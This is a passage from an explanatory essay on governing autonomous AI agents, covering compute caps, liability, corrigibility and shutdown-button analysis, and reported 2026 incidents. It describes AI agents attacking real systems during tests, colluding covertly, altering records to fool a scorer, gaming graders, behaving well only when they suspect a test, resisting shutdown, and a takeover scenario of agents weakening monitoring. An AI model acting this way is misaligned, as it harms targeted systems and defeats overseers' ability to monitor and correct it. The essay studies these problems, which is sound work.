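Aguirre would allow systems with two of the properties but manage them carefully. He argues that people would lose surprisingly little, because human scientists with powerful tools could still make most of the discoveries they want. He admits cures for some diseases would take longer. For larger jobs, he would combine several AI systems and ordinary programs in ways people can monitor, much as Drexler would.

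The scheme's weakness is the step from the fourth row to the fifth. The advanced model that only answers questions is probably the most useful tool on the list, and a short program is enough to turn it into the prohibited combination.

Keep The Future Human proposes enforcing the limit by tracking the computing power that AI developers use, capping it by law and in hardware, and making developers strictly liable for highly autonomous, general and capable systems. Tracking and caps are practical because training the largest models takes big data centres, which inspectors can find. But they limit how capable a model is, not what people do with it. The caps also need regular revision. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after four years a fixed cap would permit abilities that once required 81 times the capped amount.

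Liability acts on autonomy more directly. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that a company was careless. Suppose letting an agent work without human approval would save a company $200,000 a year but add a 1% annual chance of a $50 million accident. If the company always had to pay for the accident, its expected cost would be $500,000 a year, and it would keep human approval. If victims had to prove carelessness and succeeded only one time in five, the expected cost would be $100,000, and the company would remove human approval. Strict liability can fail when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $10 million would lose at most that amount, which again brings the expected cost down to $100,000, so the law would also have to require insurance.

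Aguirre's limits remain proposals. Existing law sets milder rules based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still build the model and sell it for use in agents. A 2024 EU directive extends no-fault liability for defective products to software, including AI, but sets no special rules for systems that are autonomous, general and capable.

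### Who could check

An inspector could not tell from a model whether a customer would later run it in a loop as an agent. The model's host could look for signs of this, because an agent tends to send long runs of requests, each containing the result of the last. But the host cannot easily tell whether a person approved each action. A script that always answers "yes" looks much like an employee who does, and a customer can write a program that copies the model's answers to another computer and executes them there.

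Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually prove mathematically that their systems have properties such as a working off switch. Such proofs are possible today only for short programs and simple properties. A scaffold is a short program, so a company might be able to prove that its scaffold never acts without approval, even though nobody could prove much about the model inside. A proof like this would help an honest company show that it complies, but it would not reveal a second scaffold running somewhere else.

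Banks, public registries and DNA laboratories may be better able to enforce a rule than model inspectors. Stein suggests requiring a person to authenticate large financial transfers and legal registrations. A bank could require this for every transfer above a certain amount without knowing whether the customer uses an agent. Narrow plug-ins are also easier to control than general ones. A regulator can judge the risks of a plug-in that only transfers cryptocurrency more easily than those of one that controls a browser, which can download a tax form or malware.

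Stein's monitoring method was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who want early warning of agents that make payments. The method counts public plug-ins, so it will stop working if agents start writing their own whenever they need them. Nobody can monitor a private copy of an open-weight model either. A rule against capable agents could therefore bind large companies and protect the most important services, but it could not stop a determined person with a good open-weight model and a computer to run it on.

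### What a temporary limit would buy

A rule against agents can delay their spread even if some people get around it. If the leading companies stopped offering agents and blocked most attempts to build them on hosted models, the most capable agents would mostly run on open-weight models, which are about six months behind in cybersecurity. Software owners take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are exploiting, so six months is about twice as long as they need to fix half of them, but far too short to install air filters in most buildings.

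The companies could also use the delay to have their tools work on the safety of agents. The delay would require a few leading developers to cooperate for a while, which is easier than getting everyone to cooperate forever. Aguirre adds that waiting is much less risky than rushing, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. Some people would die in the meantime from diseases that an agent might have helped to cure, but a catastrophe would harm far more people.

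A limit on agents alone has a serious drawback, though, because the models would keep improving while it lasted. If it collapsed after three years, people could put much more capable models into scaffolds within days, and nobody would have had any practice with agents of intermediate ability. A cap on computing would reduce this danger by slowing the improvement of models too. A complete pause on developing stronger models would be easier to define than a ban on agents, since nobody could break it by writing a few lines of code, but it would also delay better tools.

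Any temporary limit needs a condition for lifting it. Aguirre would require a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers can provide such a guarantee for many aircraft parts, but nobody can yet provide one for a capable general agent.

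## What autonomous systems are said to require

A guarantee that an autonomous agent is safe would have to cover the agent's own aims, which most use controls do not address. Identity checks, filters and bans are meant to stop people who intend harm. If a harmful aim arises inside the system, banning a user does not remove it, because the next user gets the same model.

Suppose people give an agent a million tasks a day, and 100 of those tasks come from criminals. A company that identified all the criminals could end the misuse by closing their accounts. But suppose the agent breaks into somebody's computer in one task out of 10,000, after the permitted methods fail on a hard task. That would cause 100 break-ins a day, but the tasks would come from honest users, so vetting users would not prevent any of them. Limits on what the agent can reach would still help, because they work whether the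 user or the agent chose to break in.

### What investigators found about motive

Two AI companies reported incidents of this kind in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked the models to attack a real company. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to it.

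In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they could reach was simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. The company now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

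Some of the evidence comes from rerunning the models from points in the original records. When researchers made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5's targets were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In all four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide what had happened.

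The OpenAI case was much larger. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate during tests of their hacking skills, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said the models were trying to complete the tests.

Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about the automatic scorer. The agents had already found a general way to cheat, as Cotra (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, but their written reasoning showed a concern that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected to find that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

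The attack was useless even for that purpose. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. A training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded attempts at complex cheating, and these attempts had become more common during the run.

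The agents tried to alter their own records, but the changes were meant for the scorer, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had access to about 1,300 records, nearly all from a single week, and a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its actions. METR wants companies to routinely investigate serious incidents, including how training produced the underlying "motives", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

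In both companies' cases, the users meant no harm, but the agents pursued their assigned tasks by unacceptable means. Researchers disagree about what would prevent this in more capable agents.

### A theory of agents first

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have long argued that developers need a mathematical theory of agents before they build powerful ones. In this work, which MIRI calls agent foundations, they study idealised agents, reasoning that a problem nobody can solve in a simple, fully specified case will not disappear in a complicated one.

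One concern is that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent that fights malaria and one that makes paperclips would both achieve more with extra money and computers, and both would achieve less if switched off. Staying switched on is useful for almost any unfinished task, so the concern does not depend on agents having a survival instinct. The OpenAI case provides some real evidence of this pattern, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group.

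Instrumental convergence makes mistakes in specifying values more dangerous. The malaria planner's score gave no weight to the fish that an insecticide would kill. An agent with the same score would have reason to keep spraying and to stop officials from interfering.

Self-modification raises another problem. Suppose an agent may replace its own code, but only after proving that the new version will act safely. The natural proof is to show that the new version acts only when it has proved an action safe, and that whatever it proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent could give its successor a weaker system that it can prove reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle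 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, becomes difficult when an agent deals with copies of itself. Suppose two copies must each decide whether to cooperate, without communicating. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Refusing earns a copy one more point than cooperating, whatever the other does. But identical programs in identical situations choose the same way, so the copies will either both refuse and get 1 point each or both cooperate and get 3.

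Which choice is rational matters to a company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another, because the copies could cooperate by concealing misconduct. In the OpenAI case, agents often helped the group at the expense of their own tasks. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because models had learned to work in teams during training, so the case is not evidence that they reasoned about being copies, but it does show that developers cannot assume copies will act independently.

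### Why a maximiser resists or invites shutdown

The best-studied problem in agent foundations is how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose the district health office turns its malaria planner into an agent that maximises the expected number of cases prevented, and gives it a stop button. The agent will prevent 1,000 cases if it works all season, but only 400 if officials stop it partway, and there is a 20% chance that they will.

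If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect to prevent

*0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 400 = 880 cases*

If disabling the button takes effort that would have prevented ten cases, the agent can expect to prevent 990. It therefore disables the button. In general, it does so whenever

*chance of being stopped × loss from being stopped > cost of disabling the button*

Here the left side is 0.2 × 600 = 120, and the right side is 10. The agent would leave the button alone only if the chance of being stopped were below about 1.7%.

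An obvious remedy is to give the agent a bonus when it is stopped. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the bonus, assuming the agent also loses ten points by provoking officials into pressing the button.

| Score if stopped, including bonus | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Provoke officials into pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (no bonus) | 880 | **990** | 390 |
| 1,000 | **1,000** | 990 | 990 |
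| 1,200 | 1,040 | 990 | **1,190** |

The agent resists shutdown if the bonus is too small and tries to cause it if the bonus is too large, perhaps by ordering something so alarming that officials rush to stop it. It leaves the button alone only if the bonus is about right, and the right amount keeps changing. An agent that scores 1,000 for being stopped would disable the button if cheap nets raised the value of finishing the season to 1,300, and would try to get itself stopped if a flood reduced that value to 600.

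The bonus could instead adjust automatically, so that being stopped always earns the agent the same score it would expect if nobody stopped it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined this idea in *Corrigibility* and found that it creates new faults. An agent that expects the same score whether or not it is stopped has no reason to maintain the button. If repairing a loose wire meant handling one fewer case, the agent would leave the wire loose. It might also build a helper program that has no button.

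The agent could also exploit the formula. Suppose the nets are equally likely to arrive sound, which would prevent 1,000 cases, or rotten, which would prevent 400. The agent's expected score is then 700. But if it arranges for officials to press the button exactly when the nets are rotten, the nets are always sound when nobody presses it. The expected score without a press becomes 1,000, and the bonus raises the score after a press to match, so the agent gains 300 points without preventing any more cases.

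*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) takes another approach, making the agent uncertain about what people want. Suppose the agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If officials always judge correctly, asking them first is worth 6, because they will block the plan if it is bad. The agent therefore has a reason to leave them in control.

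That reason to ask officials becomes weaker as the agent becomes more confident in its plan. In this example, asking is better only if the probability that officials judge correctly is higher than the probability that the plan is good. An agent that was 99% sure its plan was good would therefore ask only officials who were right more than 99% of the time. If it was sure because its developers had left something out of its values, it would ignore people when they needed to correct it.

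These results show that obedience is not a simple feature to add to a maximiser, but they do not show that useful agents have to be maximisers. The OpenAI agents did not behave like programs with one fixed goal. Some read about the attack, called it unethical and refused to join. One hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead because another agent had posted "GO". OpenAI also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. A maximiser pursuing only its score would not change that much because of different instructions.

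Defenders of the formal approach expect this flexibility to disappear as systems become more capable. They accept that ordinary training can direct today's models, but think it will fail once a system can plan around its training. The persistence of the OpenAI agents gives this some support, because reinforcement learning on hard tasks rewards systems for not giving up. But nobody has shown that the trend ends in a pure maximiser. Time is also a problem for the formal approach. MIRI itself moved most of its effort to policy and public communication in 2024 because it doubted that technical research would succeed soon enough.

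### Delegating questions that nobody has answered

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argues that even if developers solved the shutdown problem and could give an agent any goal, they would not know which goal to choose. Dai points out that an AI with wide powers will face questions in ethics and other parts of philosophy that people have not settled, and that it may be unsafe to let it act on bad answers.

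The malaria agent could face such a question quite soon. Suppose it proposes releasing genetically modified mosquitoes that would wipe out a species. Officials would have to decide whether a species matters apart from its usefulness to people. The plan would also change how many people are born. If one policy leads to 10 million people with an average wellbeing of 8, and another leads to 12 million with an average of 7, the second has more total wellbeing (84 million against 80 million) but less per person. Philosophers have argued for decades about which is better, and every known answer has consequences that many people find unacceptable.

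An agent could refer these questions to people, but Dai is not confident that people would answer them well. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai suggests that human values may be unreliable outside the conditions in which they developed, much as an AI model can fail on unfamiliar data. People who suddenly had vast power, or whose AI advisers could argue for anything, might endorse things they would have rejected after careful thought, and an agent that faithfully followed them would make those mistakes permanent.

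Dai therefore thinks that safe delegation may require an understanding of how to do philosophy, which *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) calls metaphilosophy. People make progress on confusing questions without an established method, but nobody can explain the process well enough to program it. Training a model to do philosophy is also difficult, because a model can learn mathematics from a program that checks its proofs, but no such program exists for ethics. If developers rewarded arguments that philosophers rated highly, the model might learn to produce persuasive arguments instead of correct ones. AI could then speed up technology much more than it speeds up the thinking needed to use technology wisely.

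The main objection is that people have always delegated without settling these questions. A health minister does not need a theory of population ethics to appoint an official, and parents do not need one to choose a guardian. An agent could spend years on uncontroversial tasks, such as buying nets, without deciding what a species is worth. It could leave anything irreversible to institutions that handle moral disagreement by voting or compromise.

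This works only if the agent can recognise a philosophical question when one arises. Under a budget formula that discounts future benefits by 5% a year, preventing 100 deaths in 50 years counts for less than preventing nine today, yet the formula looks like ordinary accounting. Competition would also put an agent that stopped to deliberate at a disadvantage. Dai's argument is therefore strong against giving an AI permanent control over a society, where nobody could later correct a wrong answer, but much weaker against letting an agent run a purchasing department.

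### Training, written principles and tests

Most leading AI companies have chosen a more experimental approach than either MIRI or Dai recommends. They write a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describes how they want a model to behave, then train the model to follow it, test the result and correct the faults they find. On this view, alignment is an engineering problem that developers can reduce a little with each version, even if they never have a theory of it.

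Some results from 2026 support this. When Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from training. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the later Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

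OpenAI has begun rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. This addresses an identifiable cause of its incident, in which agents kept looking for ways to complete tasks that may have had no solution. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's cases, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

However, training can teach a model to satisfy its grader instead of its users. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what users want, as it usually does. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed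 which it did. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. This suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, though it does not show how much would remain after a company's usual safety training.

A model that seeks approval from its grader has a reason to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Models also increasingly recognise tests. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

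Suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of test cases and always behaved well when it did, but acted harmfully half the time when it did not. Its tests would show harm in only

*0.04 × 0.5 = 2% of cases*

If the model suspected a test in 10% of ordinary use, the rate of harm there would be 45%. These behaviour rates are invented, and a model that considers whether it is in a test may behave the same either way. But both a safe model and one that recognises tests could have a low rate of harm in tests. Anthropic had this difficulty with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, which Anthropic had built.

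Tests also miss situations that nobody thought to create. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment of this severity. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written claims about a simulation were convincing.

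Critics think that repairing one fault at a time misses a deeper problem. The blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating what happened as "mostly prosaic". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne question what they call the alignment survival story, in which AI becomes extremely powerful but people survive because they align it. One of their objections is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with people's.

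The experimental approach makes sense for today's agents because developers can learn from failures they survive. Aviation became safe partly in this way, but aircraft do not try to deceive their inspectors. The approach depends on noticing failures while they are small, so it becomes less reliable if more capable models hide their faults or if the first serious failure is irreversible.

### Engineering around an imperfect agent

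Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on limiting what an agent can do than on improving the agent. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but argue that people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. They think researchers who worry about superintelligence give up on preventing this too early and then have to depend entirely on alignment.

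Their methods come mostly from existing engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, so a program that buys mosquito nets could pay approved suppliers but not open new accounts. A fail-safe puts the system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. A circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a limit, as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. Designers can also make actions reversible, for example by holding each payment for a day.

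Under these measures, Narayanan and Kapoor would have people set the limits, monitor the results and intervene when something unusual happens. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of work. A person would not have to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such approval either becomes a formality or makes the system too slow to compete.

They also reject the paperclip maximiser scenario, in which an AI takes over the world because somebody told it to make paperclips. They argue that a system would have to perform well in less important jobs before a company gave it that much power. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, for example, would never be put in charge of a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem too, and expect better AI to help detect it.

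The OpenAI incident gives their position some support. OpenAI had software to monitor models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Staff had also noticed some of the forbidden communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in July did not know how significant that communication was. Better organisation and ordinary precautions might have prevented the attack without any advance in alignment.

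Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, draw this conclusion, but they acknowledge that they had earlier paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem that needs new research as well as wider use of known methods. They still expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

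The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours resilience against harms that get past those controls. It argues that stopping the spread of AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. An agent that escaped its restrictions would still have to get past a bank's fraud checks and a laboratory's DNA screening.

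The promotion argument is the weakest part of their case. It assumes that people grant an agent power gradually, after it has earned trust. The OpenAI agents obtained access that nobody had granted them, during tests meant to establish whether they were safe. A system that can tell when it is being tested could also earn a promotion it does not deserve.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the least cautious organisations determine how quickly AI spreads. It responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, who said that safety concerns slow AI adoption in high-stakes work and cited a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project replies that doctors started using chatbots on their own, and cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It expects the most important early users to be AI companies, governments and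 armed forces. AI companies have strong reasons to give agents broad access to their own research, and few outsiders can inspect how they do it.

Control also becomes harder if agents can persuade people to remove the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, which is some evidence against the prediction but does not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly.

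Cotra considers the OpenAI case more than halfway from the test-cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the scenario Cotra fears, agents first maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, then weaken its monitoring and recruit more capable models as the company develops them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who view AI as a normal technology, draw the opposite lesson. They reply that the misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, which they see as evidence that dangers will appear gradually enough for people to respond.

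The agents' poor concealment is only weak evidence for that optimism, because they were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. But Cotra's measure of progress towards a takeover is a personal judgement, and staying hidden for months would be much harder than sustaining an attack for a week. Engineering controls look sufficient for an agent that can do only limited damage before somebody notices. The comparison with ordinary technology leaves open whether they are enough for an agent that can defeat them.

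### How people govern agents they do not understand

Even if autonomous systems need alignment, they may not need a formal solution to it. People are autonomous, and nobody has a mathematical theory of their goals. An employer cannot prove that a new accountant is honest, and the two may disagree about ethics. The employer therefore checks references, limits what the accountant can sign for and hires an auditor. These measures work because upbringing, conscience and fear of prison make most accountants honest enough.

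Companies are an even closer comparison. A large company can pursue profit for a century, gather resources and resist attempts to break it up, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. It can also be more capable than any individual. Societies control companies through liability, inspections, competition and the threat of dissolution, without solving the shutdown problem. These controls are far from perfect. Tobacco companies, for example, concealed the dangers of smoking for decades. But the controls usually work well enough for societies to survive and correct the failures.

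These examples show that people can safely use some autonomous agents without first having a formal or philosophical solution to alignment. They also suggest that "aligned" can mean "reliable enough within these limits", a much easier standard to meet than a guarantee for every situation.

But human institutions rely on facts about people that may not apply to AI. Accountants resemble the people who hire them, so employers have a lifetime of experience in judging them. Accountants also differ from one another, so one may reject a fraud that tempts another. They cannot copy themselves, they need sleep and they want to avoid prison. Companies are also made up of people, any of whom may refuse an order or go to the police. Hundreds of copies of one model joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the few that declined were not enough to stop it.

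Human government also works because no ordinary person or company is powerful enough to make a failure permanent. Absolute monarchs were that powerful, and the usual remedy was to divide their power, as nobody found a reliable way to produce good kings. The same reasoning favours keeping AI agents limited and replaceable over trying to perfect one that rules everybody.

The step from alignment to formal solutions therefore needs another premise, that the agent is so capable that its first serious failure could be impossible to correct. Yudkowsky accepts this premise for superintelligent systems, which is why examples of well-behaved employees do not persuade him. If it is true, trial and error is unacceptable, and developers would need very strong grounds for confidence before switching such an agent on. Those grounds might come from a formal theory, a much better understanding of what happens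 inside trained networks, or a design like Bengio's that tries to avoid goals altogether. Nobody has shown that a formal theory is the only way, or that it would be enough, since a proof about an idealised agent applies to a real one only if the two match.

For less capable agents, the methods employers use to build trust in staff are a reasonable start, but trust should grow more slowly than it does with people. A bank might raise a clerk's approval limit from $10,000 to $1 million after ten honest years, because the clerk is still the same person and people's characters are fairly stable. An agent's developer may replace the model every few months, and the new version has no track record. Even an unchanged model may handle thousands of small payments correctly and then behave differently when a task is impossible or the sum is large enough to matter.
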